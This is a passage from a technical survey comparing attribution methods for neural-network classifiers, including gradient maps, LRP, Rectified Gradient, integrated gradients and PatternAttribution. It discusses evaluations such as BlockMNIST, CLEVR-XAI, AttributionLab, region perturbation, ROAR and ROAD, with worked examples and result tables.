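To check that background features matter less than object features, they outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. They then blocked the activations of hidden neurons that lay on the background or on the object, a few at a time and in random order. They measured the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, a difference that stays the same when the same function is added to every logit. Blocking object features affected this difference more than blocking background features did.

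The next step in the argument has weaker support. The researchers looked at the hidden layers' activations for several images and judged that the network kept background features about as often as object features, but they left the counting to future work. The hypothesis also explains only why the background is not blank, not why neighbouring background pixels have such different derivatives.

The researchers also tracked derivatives through the layers of Inception V4, a large photograph classifier, using an image of a lighter on a uniform background. The background derivatives were relatively small in the layers near the output but grew on the way back to the image, so the final map marked the background strongly. The researchers attributed this to the repeated multiplication in the chain rule, which can make small errors grow exponentially. But the derivatives on the object pass back through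 the same layers, so multiplication alone does not explain why the background derivatives grow faster.

### Rectified Gradient

If irrelevant features get through on the way forward, one could block them on the way back. **Rectified Gradient** does this at every ReLU layer. Let a be a neuron's activation and R the gradient that has reached it from above. The method passes R on only if

a · R > τ,

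and otherwise replaces it with zero. The threshold τ is a chosen percentile q of the products a · R in that layer. With q = 98, only the top 2 per cent of neurons pass anything on. At the image, the method multiplies the result by the pixel values and sets negative products to zero.

Kim and colleagues justified multiplying activation by gradient with the example score a1 + 10·a2 − 100·a3 + 1000·a4 at the activations (3, 2, 1, 0). Selecting by activation alone gives a1, and selecting by gradient alone gives a4, which contributes nothing because its value is zero. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so selecting by product gives a2, which contributes most in favour of the class.

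Rectified Gradient applies gradient × input to each hidden neuron and uses the resulting contributions to decide which neurons to keep. It discards the others, so its map does not add up to the score. With the threshold τ set to 0, it gives the same map as Guided Backprop multiplied by the pixel values, with the negative products removed.

The threshold q strongly affects what the map shows. For photographs of a butterfly, the map highlighted the butterfly and flowers or grass when q was between 80 and 90, but mainly the spots on its wings when q was above 95. Since the network is the same in each case, a blank background at q = 98 is weak evidence that the network did not use the flowers.

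In the random-patch comparison, the researchers thresholded the other methods' maps to make them about as sparse as Rectified Gradient's. Rectified Gradient and DeepLIFT assigned little relevance to the patch, while gradient maps, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients all assigned it a noticeable amount. Two of the methods that failed, gradient × input and integrated gradients, are decompositions, so the results do not separate methods that measure sensitivities from those that measure contributions.

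They also replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant and trained new networks on the altered images. Lower is better in both results columns of the table. The middle column gives the average accuracy after replacing the highest-ranked pixels, and the right-hand column gives the average shortfall from perfect accuracy after replacing the lowest-ranked pixels.

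| Ranking of the pixels | Highest-ranked replaced | Lowest-ranked replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Gradient map | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| Gradient × input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.539 | 0.338 |

The gradient map did no better than a random ranking. The decompositions did slightly better, and Rectified Gradient clearly led only in the right-hand column, so it was good at identifying pixels the new networks did not need. This supports the method but not necessarily the hypothesis behind it, because a rule that keeps only the largest contributions could find useful pixels whatever causes the noise.

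### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, created BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a square made of lines and looks the same in both classes. The blocks are placed in random order, so the position of the uninformative block varies between images.

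They trained an 18-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. All the networks classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the null block to zero left the prediction unchanged for almost every image, so they did not need the null block to choose the class.

The gradient maps of the ordinary networks marked the null block as well as the digit, while those of the adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. The result was the same with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten.

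They attributed this to **feature leakage**, in which the map for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. If the digit is at the bottom of one image but at the top of many others, the map for that image marks the top too. To test this, they built a version of the collection with the digit always on top. The ordinary networks' gradient maps now marked the digit and left the null block almost blank. The null block still contained the same lines, so the lines cannot have caused the earlier marks there.

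Shah and colleagues also considered whether the poor maps were left over from the network's random initial weights. This is unlikely, because on four standard image datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

However, leakage does not explain the nonzero derivatives in the random patch. The patch was always in the same corner, so no training image had an informative feature there. Uninformative pixels may therefore have nonzero derivatives for more than one reason.

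#### Why a network might leak

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage can arise. Each image has ten inputs, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a solution that separates the classes by the largest possible margin and leaks completely. Apart from a constant factor, its score is

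f(x) = ReLU(S + 1) − ReLU(−S + 1), with S = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5.

The network adds up the values at the five positions where a signal can occur. It classifies every image correctly, but its score depends only on the sum, so the gradient has the same size at all five positions. The gradient is zero at the other five, which never contain a signal. Networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way after ordinary training.

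An adversary can exploit the summing. If the signal is 1 and the adversary may lower each input by 0.35, the sum falls from 1 to −0.75 and the prediction flips. Adversarial training therefore favours a different solution. The researchers conjectured one for attacks approaching 0.5 per input, which has a separate pair of neurons for each position:

ReLU(3·xi − 1) − ReLU(−3·xi − 1).

When a position is empty, both of its neurons are off, so the derivative there is zero. At the position with the signal, one of the two neurons is on. The researchers could not prove that adversarial training leads to this solution, but the most influential neurons in their trained networks did respond to single positions, and most of the biases were negative, as the formula requires.

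In the leaking network, the gradient map correctly shows the score's sensitivity to each position. Writing a signal into an empty position would change the score, just as drawing a digit over the null block might change the answer in BlockMNIST. But the map is a misleading guide to where the evidence is in this particular image.

#### Decompositions on the same images

Gradient × input would solve the problem in the simplified data, because the empty positions are zero and would receive no attribution. The null block in BlockMNIST is not empty, so multiplying by the pixel values does not necessarily remove its attribution.

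Shah and colleagues applied integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion (covering parts of the image and measuring the change in the output) to the ordinary networks. All five methods marked the null block as well as the digit. With the convolutional network, LRP sometimes marked only the null block, and it still marked the null block when the digit was always on top. After that network was adversarially trained, LRP was the only method that still marked the null block.

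The researchers judged these example maps by eye, and a different choice of rules could change the result for LRP. The maps are still direct evidence that a decomposition can mark pixels that carry no information about the class.

Occlusion measures changes in the output directly, so given its result, the null block must have had some effect on the score, at least when occlusion covered only part of the block. A decomposition that gives the block relevance may therefore be faithful to the score, even though the block almost never decides the class.

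### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced a more realistic benchmark in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Its 10,000 computer-generated images each show three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For 39,761 of the questions, a single object determines the answer. The rendering program records which pixels belong to which object, so the researchers can compare a heatmap with the pixels of the right object. Another 100,000 questions involve comparing, counting or locating several objects.

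The network answered 98.2 per cent of the single-object questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored each heatmap in two ways. Mass accuracy is the fraction of the total relevance that falls on the correct pixels. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that are correct, where K is the number of correct pixels in the image.

The least demanding test counted all the objects as correct and only the grey surface as wrong. The averages for some of the methods were:

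| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | above 0.90 | above 0.72 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | above 0.90 | above 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, grey baseline | above 0.90 | above 0.72 |
| Gradient map | at most 0.73 | at most 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | at most 0.73 | at most 0.49 |
| Gradient × input | at most 0.73 | at most 0.49 |

When only the target object counted as correct, LRP beat integrated gradients by at least 0.11 in mass accuracy and 0.08 in rank accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for decomposition from data where the informative pixels are known.

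But the results do not favour decompositions in general. Gradient × input did slightly worse than the gradient map. LRP did very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer, which is unsurprising because the rule is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks. LRP's best results came from α = 1 and β = 0 in the hidden layers and a special rule for pixels. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures for the object in question when the baseline was black instead of grey.

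A grey baseline largely removes the grey surface from the heatmap, whether or not the network uses that surface. Arras and colleagues similarly noted that gradient × input would probably have scored better if they had shifted the pixel values to have an average of zero, because the surface values would then have been close to zero.

They also chose the best settings for each method using the benchmark itself, without setting aside separate questions for the final comparison. SmoothGrad benefited too: its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the noise levels and numbers of copies that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The best mass scores came from squaring the relevances when combining the three colour channels, which favours maps with a few large values. If one pixel on an object has a relevance of 3 and one on the surface has a relevance of 1, squaring raises the object's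 fraction from 75 to 90 per cent.

The benchmark assumes that the network bases its answer on the object the question is about. A network could recognize a shape partly from the empty space around it, so the researchers used scenes in which objects often stand close together or overlap. They also repeated the comparison with questions about colour alone, which they argued can be answered only from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the assumption was reasonable for the other questions too.

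### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argued that planting informative features is not enough, because a network may learn to use only some of them. They demonstrated this with a toy example of two images, one per class. Each image had one object in the centre and another near the edge, and either object was enough to identify the class. The trained network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the objects near the edge. When shown only the central objects, its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing. A heatmap that ignored the centre would therefore have described this network correctly, but would have been marked wrong if judged against all the planted features.

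They therefore set the weights of their networks by hand. One network finds the most common colour in an image with four coloured patches. It recognizes each colour with combinations of ReLUs such as

ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) ),

which is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the same expression for the next threshold gives a detector for a single brightness value. The network combines three of these to detect a colour and then counts the pixels of that colour. In the correct map, pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, pixels of the other three colours count against it and the background counts for nothing.

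Zhang and colleagues did not rank plain gradient maps, so their results compare decompositions with each other and with methods such as Guided Backprop. The results again show that the choice of baseline matters. Integrated gradients failed their faithfulness test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the background, a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel) that is hard to tell from black by eye.

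DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT, found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed the test when the researchers ignored signs and failed when they counted only positive or only negative relevance. It also gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour on VGG-16, a network with ordinary trained weights. This is a serious failure because the sign is supposed to be one of the main advantages of decomposition over a gradient map.

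Another hand-built network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and returns the remainder after division by 30. LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were close to perfect on this task, each scoring 0.975 in an adapted insertion test, compared with 0.902 for Guided Backprop and 0.500 for a random map. But the test could hardly have shown whether these three methods mark the background, because the useless pixels were black. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients leave black pixels blank when the baseline is black, as does LRP with its basic rule.

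The researchers also used the colour-counting network to check tests that judge heatmaps by replacing pixels. They made the network respond unpredictably to any colour outside its designed set, as a trained network might to unfamiliar images. They ranked eight methods by an insertion test and by how closely their heatmaps matched the correct map. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.02, compared with 0.42 for a version without the unpredictable response. For a deletion test, the figures were 0.47 and 0.61. The two versions are not fully comparable, because the correct map included only positive contributions in one and both positive and negative ones in the other. Even so, replacing pixels can give a misleading ranking when the network was not designed or trained to handle the replacement colour.

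### Suppressor variables

A pixel can be uninformative by itself and still be useful in combination with another pixel. Suppose that

x1 = s + n and x2 = n,

where the signal s is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise n has nothing to do with the class. The difference x1 − x2 equals s, so a linear model with this score never makes a mistake. The second input is a **suppressor variable**, which the model uses to cancel the noise in the first.

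If n follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a classifier given only x2 is right half the time. One given only x1 is right 69 per cent of the time, and one given both is always right.

Something similar could happen in a photograph. The brightness of a pixel on a car depends on the paint and the light, while the brightness of the sky depends mostly on the light. A network could use the sky to correct for the light and judge the paint more accurately, even if the sky looks the same on average behind every kind of car.

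Both kinds of heatmap highlight the suppressor, x2. The derivatives of x1 − x2 are 1 and −1, so the gradient map gives the two inputs equal weight. With s = 1 and n = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and the basic LRP rule gives them shares of 3 and −2, as in the earlier example. With n = 10, the shares are 11 and −10, although the score is still 1. Conservation holds in both cases but doesn't prevent x2 from receiving relevance.

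The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives x2 nothing when the inputs are 3 and 2, but it has the same problem for the other class, whose score is x2 − x1. With s = −1 and n = 2, the inputs are 1 and 2 and the score is 1. Only x2 contributes positively, so the rule gives it the entire score.

Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014 in work on interpreting linear models of brain recordings. Wilming and colleagues later worked out how a range of heatmap methods behave on a similar two-input problem and found that most give the suppressor some importance.

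#### Patterns instead of weights

Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, proposed two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, that aim to separate signal from noise. As *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) describes them, they treat the input to each neuron as the sum of an informative signal and an uninformative distractor. The signal is the neuron's output y multiplied by a **pattern** a, which the methods estimate from data. For a linear neuron,

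a = cov(x, y) / var(y),

where the covariance cov(x, y) measures how strongly the input and the output vary together, and var(y) is the variance of the output.

In the example, y = x1 − x2 = s. Since s and n are unrelated, the covariance of x1 with y equals the variance of s, and the covariance of x2 with y is zero. The pattern, which shows which inputs vary with the signal, is therefore (1, 0). The weights used to extract the signal are (1, −1).

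PatternNet replaces the weights with patterns in the backward pass. PatternAttribution is a form of deep Taylor decomposition that, according to *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), searches for each neuron's root point in the direction of its pattern. From the input (3, 2), moving against the pattern (1, 0) leads to the root (2, 2), which gives x1 the whole score of 1 and x2 nothing. For the other class, at the input (1, 2), the root is also (2, 2), and x1 again receives the whole score.

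PatternAttribution uses facts about the data that one could not recover from the model's function alone. Suppose the same model, x1 − x2, receives different images, in which x1 contains only the signal and x2 contains unrelated noise of equal variance. The pattern is now (½, −½), so x2 is no longer blank in the heatmap, even though the weights and the score at any given input have not changed.

#### Whether marking the suppressor is an error

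A defender of ordinary heatmaps can reply that a map that leaves x2 blank is unfaithful to the model, because the model uses x2. Setting x2 to zero changes the score, and in the example above, a classifier gets almost a third fewer answers right when x2 is removed altogether.

This reply is correct about the model, but it does not justify reading the map as evidence for the class. A doctor who sees a heatmap mark a region of a scan may infer that the region looks different in sick patients. That inference is false if the region is a suppressor, even when the map describes the model accurately. PatternAttribution suits the doctor better, while the ordinary methods suit an engineer who wants to know which changes to the input could disrupt the classifier.

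In the planted-data experiments, a pixel that carries no information by itself is a fair test only if it is also useless in combination with other pixels. The random patch meets this condition, but CLEVR-XAI's grey surface may not, because the lighting varies from scene to scene and a network could use the surface to correct for this when judging an object's colour. The benchmark would count relevance on the surface as an error even if the network used the surface in this way.

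## Comparisons on photographs and text by removing the highlighted parts

Samek and colleagues (2017) compared gradient and LRP maps for two photographs that GoogleNet, a 2014 convolutional network, had correctly labelled "volcano" and "coffee cup". The gradient maps were speckled, and the volcano's map had large values in the plain sky, which the researchers did not consider evidence of a volcano. The LRP maps marked the shape of the mountain and the rounded outline of the cup.

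Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) describe the same pattern in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, where the gradient map for a photograph of a scooter marked the empty street. They do not call this a mistake about sensitivity, because they argue that putting motorbike-like shapes on the street would certainly raise the "scooter" score. That is a large change, however, like repainting the flowers in the rooster photograph.

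LRP maps also sometimes highlight areas outside the object. For the 20 classes in the Pascal VOC 2007 photo collection, the same paper compares the relevance outside a box around the object with the relevance inside it. Most of the relevance for aeroplanes and sheep was inside the box, but the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas.

### Heatmap file sizes

One way to compare heatmaps without judging them by eye is to measure how well they compress. A computer can store a smooth or mostly empty picture in a small file, while random speckle takes up more space. In their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues argued that a good heatmap should be as sparse and non-random as possible, and used file size as a secondary measure of quality. They compared gradient maps, LRP and deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal back through the network and discards negative values on the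 way. The average sizes in kilobytes were:

| Photographs | Format | Gradient map | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 (mostly objects) | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places (scenes) | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

On ILSVRC2012, a part of ImageNet, the LRP files were 13 per cent smaller than the gradient files as PNGs and 41 per cent smaller as JPEGs. The LRP file was smaller for almost every photograph. The LRP maps came from the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, so the result does not extend to the epsilon rule, which follows the gradient much more closely.

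File size confirms that the gradient maps were noisier, but it does not measure faithfulness. A blank heatmap has the smallest file and explains nothing, and blurring a heatmap shrinks its file even when the speckle it removes is accurate.

### Region perturbation

The main test in the 2015 paper was **region perturbation**, which has four steps:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their values in the heatmap, highest first.
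2. Overwrite the highest-ranked region with random values and record the new score.
3. Overwrite the next region as well, record the score again, and continue until L regions are gone.
4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps and all the images.

The result is the **area over the perturbation curve** (AOPC). With x(k) for the image after the first k overwrites, it is

AOPC = average over images of 1/(L + 1) · Σk [ f(x(0)) − f(x(k)) ],

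where k runs from 0 to L. A high AOPC means that the score fell quickly, so the heatmap put important regions near the top.

Suppose an image has a score of 10 and three regions, and that overwriting these regions lowers the score by 5, 3 and 1 respectively, regardless of the order in which they are overwritten.

| Order of overwriting | Scores | Falls | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect first | 10, 5, 2, 1 | 0, 5, 8, 9 | 5.5 |
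| Random order, on average | 10, 7, 4, 1 | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 4.5 |
| Smallest effect first | 10, 9, 6, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 3.5 |

All three orders end at the same score, but the AOPC is highest when the most important region is removed first. The random order is the baseline. A heatmap with a lower AOPC than this baseline ranks the regions misleadingly, at least for this purpose.

### LRP and gradient maps in 2015

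Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 photographs from each of the three collections. They used two convolutional networks without retraining them. One had been trained on the MIT Places collection to recognize places, and it classified the MIT Places and SUN397 photographs. The other had been trained on ImageNet and classified the ImageNet photographs.

Each region was 9 × 9 pixels, or 0.157 per cent of the image. The researchers overwrote 100 regions, which together covered 15.7 per cent, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They explained the class the network predicted, whether or not it was correct.

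LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. The gap between the heatmaps and the random order was largest on ILSVRC2012. According to the researchers, this is because the background matters less in a photograph of an object than in a cluttered scene, where evidence is almost everywhere, so even a random region is likely to matter.

The gradient maps beat the random order on the MIT Places photographs, at least at first, but did worse than random on SUN397. The researchers suggested that the SUN397 photographs differ from the network's training images, and that training does not properly control how the score varies around unfamiliar images, which would make derivatives there unreliable.

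This may be part of the reason, but it does not easily explain why the epsilon rule also did well on SUN397. In a ReLU network with a small ε, that rule gives nearly the same map as gradient × input. If the derivatives were useless on these photographs, multiplying them by the pixel values should not have produced a good map. Something else about the gradient map probably contributed to its failure.

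In the 2017 paper, Samek and colleagues reported a similar comparison for GoogleNet on 5,040 ILSVRC2012 photographs. The score again fell much faster when they overwrote regions in the order given by LRP. All three networks are convolutional and date from the mid-2010s, so these results are historical evidence about a type of classifier that has since changed considerably.

### Removing words

Researchers can apply the same idea to text by deleting words instead of overwriting regions. In the 2017 paper, Samek and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognize the topics of documents in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic. They scored each word by its gradient or its relevance, then deleted the highest-ranked words from 4,154 documents by setting the corresponding inputs to zero. Accuracy fell more with LRP's ranking than with the gradient's.

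The network correctly classified one document, about the sickness people feel in space, as medical. Both methods marked "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". LRP also gave negative relevance to "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle", words that counted against the medical topic and suggested a discussion about space. The gradient's values had no sign, so they could not separate these words from the medical ones.

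That difference alone can affect the test results. LRP ranks "Shuttle" near the bottom. Deleting the word should make the document look more medical, so a ranking that puts it near the top will do badly.

### Breakout

A comparison on a video game shows that the two methods measure different things about the same network. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied networks that had learned to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle at a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind the wall and knocks out many bricks without the player's help.

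The researchers trained six networks and saved each one at 200 stages of training. They computed heatmaps for the same recorded game at every stage and measured how much relevance fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, allowing for the size of each object:

r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the frame) · (area of the frame / area of the object).

If an object covers 1 per cent of the screen and receives 5 per cent of the relevance, r is 5. In the LRP maps, relevance rose first on the ball and then on the paddle. It rose on the tunnel later, after about 40 of the 200 stages, when the networks began trying to build tunnels.

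The gradient maps followed the general area of the ball, but their values were higher around the ball than on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as showing where the ball would have to be to change the network's prediction most. The gradient maps did not respond to the tunnel at all, so they did not show the change of strategy.

LRP's success with the tunnel depended on the choice of rule. The tunnel is a gap left by missing bricks, so its pixels are black. Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0 in most layers, but used the w² rule in the lowest layer because it can give relevance to black pixels. Gradient × input would have missed the tunnel because it gives black pixels zero relevance.

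The comparison also measures only where the maps highlight the image relative to objects that people consider important. A more direct test would fill in the tunnel on the screen and check whether the network's prediction changes.

The same paper reports similar interventions on photographs, but they do not compare LRP with gradient maps. An older, non-neural image classifier recognized horses unusually well. In its LRP maps, most of the relevance was in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text naming their source. Cutting out this text considerably weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

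A systematic comparison of LRP maps suggested that a neural network in the study recognized aeroplanes by using the padding that software had added at the edges of photographs to make them square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly uniform blue, much like plain sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. A heatmap that highlights a featureless blue area can therefore be correct about what the network used.

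### Large changes and missing signs

LRP's better results in the removal tests are good evidence that it is better than gradient maps at identifying regions whose removal lowers the score. This is close to what users want to know when they ask why an image received its label. But the tests disadvantage gradient maps for several reasons that have little to do with noise.

One mismatch between gradient maps and this test is the size of the change. A derivative predicts the effect of a tiny change to a pixel. If the random replacements cover the full range of brightness, the average change to a pixel is between a quarter and a half of that range, depending on its original value. Samek and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch in 2015. They wrote that lowering the score by following the gradient means moving the pixels in one very particular direction, whereas they were looking for regions where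 almost any change would destroy the prediction.

Also, region perturbation counts only decreases in the score. In the two-pixel model from the first section, f(x) = x1 + 3·x2, the object pixel x1 is 2 and the background pixel x2 is 0.1. Suppose the test overwrites pixels with random values between 0 and 2, which average 1. On average, overwriting the object pixel lowers the score by 1 and overwriting the background pixel raises it by 2.7.

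The decomposition does better on this test because it ranks the object pixel first. The gradient map ranks the background pixel first and does worse than a random order, which would raise the score by 0.85 on average at the first step. But changing the background pixel does have the largest effect, so the gradient map would have done better than the decomposition if the test had measured the size of the change in the score instead of the fall.

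The gradient maps in the 2015 study also discarded the sign of the derivatives, while the LRP maps kept the sign of the relevance. LRP could therefore leave evidence against the class until last, as in the "Shuttle" example. The study did not include a signed version of the gradient or gradient × input, so it cannot show how much of LRP's advantage came from the sign.

Signs matter even more when the test ranks whole regions. Suppose a region's score is the sum of its pixel values, and 41 of its 81 pixels have a relevance of 1 while the other 40 have a relevance of −1. The total is 1, so the region ranks low. A gradient map with the same speckle but no signs gives the region a total of 81. Adding up signed values removes much of the noise before the test begins because positive and negative values cancel, which can't happen in a map that shows only magnitudes.

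The results for the different LRP rules also suggest that clean maps were not the main reason LRP outperformed the gradient map. In 2015, the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule, although the alpha-beta rule suppresses opposing contributions. Samek and colleagues expected the two to perform about equally well with tuned settings. If the epsilon rule, which is close to gradient × input, does as well as a rule designed to depart from the gradient, LRP's advantage may come mostly from multiplying by the input and keeping the sign.

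This is somewhat uncertain because the researchers tried the epsilon rule with both ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, and only the smaller value keeps the rule close to gradient × input.

In the text test, LRP had a further advantage because deleting a word sets its input to zero, which is also the reference point for the basic and epsilon rules. In a linear model, deleting a word lowers the score by exactly its gradient × input, so no other ranking can make the score fall faster. Samek and colleagues argued in 2015 that region perturbation does not favour LRP, because the test does not rely on conservation. The test indeed doesn't rely on conservation, but a test can still favour a method if it replaces deleted inputs with the same reference value that the method uses.

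### Images unlike the training data

Whichever method is being tested, the classifier may respond unpredictably to replacement colours, like the colour-counting network in the previous section, so its score may fall even if no important information is missing.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by replacing a randomly chosen 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

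Their solution was **Remove and Retrain** (ROAR), the test behind their SmoothGrad results in an earlier section. It trains new networks on images without the highest-ranked pixels. Since these networks are trained with pixels missing, a fall in accuracy should mean that useful information was removed.

The study's three basic methods were the gradient, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and Guided Backprop. Removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level of removal and in all three photograph collections. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the three methods was only 3.62 percentage points on ImageNet, 4.22 on a collection of bird photographs and 5.17 on a collection of food photographs. Retraining thus almost eliminated the difference between a gradient method and a decomposition.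 The study did not include LRP.

These gradient rankings used the signed derivative. Ranking by its square, which gives the same order as an ordinary gradient map, did slightly better than random, and so did squared integrated gradients. Discarding the sign helped here, although it hurt in region perturbation, probably because a retrained network can still use evidence against one class to choose between classes, so removing that evidence lowers accuracy.

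Experiments on smaller images also gave poor results for decompositions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10 and found that integrated gradients was bad at finding important pixels, even though its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backprop did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone.

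### The network or the data

ROAR introduces a new problem because it measures the accuracy of new networks, which may rely on different pixels than the original network that the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that AOPC measures one particular network, while ROAR is more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues accepted that the networks differ, but argued that the result is still meaningful. If accuracy falls after removal and retraining, the removed pixels very probably informed the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. They tested the procedure on artificial data, where each example consists of 16 numbers,

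x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10.

The class depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 numbers depend on z. The noise η affects all 16 and is much larger than the signal, and ε adds a small amount of separate noise to each number.

The researchers then removed the 12 uninformative numbers first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 were gone. They concluded that retraining reveals a bad ranking that would look good in the older test.

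But the 12 numbers are suppressor variables, like x2 in the previous section, because the model can use them to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. Removing them disrupts the original model, so the test without retraining gave the correct result for that model, while ROAR's result was correct for the data. A heatmap that marks the suppressors would score worse under ROAR, even though the model uses them.

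Neighbouring pixels cause a similar problem in photographs. If a heatmap marks scattered pixels, the new network can often recover the missing values from the pixels next to them, even though the original network may have relied on the marked pixels.

### The shape of the removed area

Retraining also exposes the new network to the pattern of missing pixels, which the original network never saw. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this as a weakness of ROAR. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyzed it mathematically in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

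In their example, the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test removes pixels on the object's side. The new network can then infer the class from the position of the gap, without using the object itself. Its accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad result.

For the general case, let C be the class, M the mask that shows which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Write I(x′; C) for the mutual information between x′ and C, which measures how much the altered image reveals about the class and limits how accurate a network can be. It satisfies

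I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third corrects for the second, but it is zero if the altered image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as it does when every gap is filled with the same conspicuous colour. A random mask contains no information about the class, so the information leaked by the heatmaps' masks may help explain why the heatmaps did worse than random in ROAR.

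Rong and colleagues make the gaps hard to detect by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little random noise. They call this test Remove and Debias (ROAD). They found that, with the gaps filled this way, ROAD can test the original network instead of a retrained one without significantly changing the results. Skipping the retraining reduces computation by up to 99 per cent.

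ROAD also made the rankings of methods more consistent. In the older procedure, the ranking of integrated gradients and two smoothed variants depended on whether the test removed the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first, whereas ROAD ranked them the same both ways. This improves the test, but comparing versions of integrated gradients does not show whether decompositions are better than gradient maps.

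#### Blurred maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another effect of the mask's shape. They removed parts of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle of the same total area, and retrained the network each time. Neither choice used any information about a network. Accuracy on the altered photographs was:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
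|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A rectangle can cover a whole bird, but the bird stays recognizable when only scattered pixels are removed. Random rectangles therefore score far better than random pixels on ROAR, although both are worthless as explanations.

The researchers then blurred existing heatmaps or replaced each value with the largest value nearby. They tested each change on three image collections, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, which gave 81 before-and-after comparisons for each change. The maps included gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 comparisons, and taking the largest nearby value improved it in 74. With ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76, so better infilling did not solve this problem.

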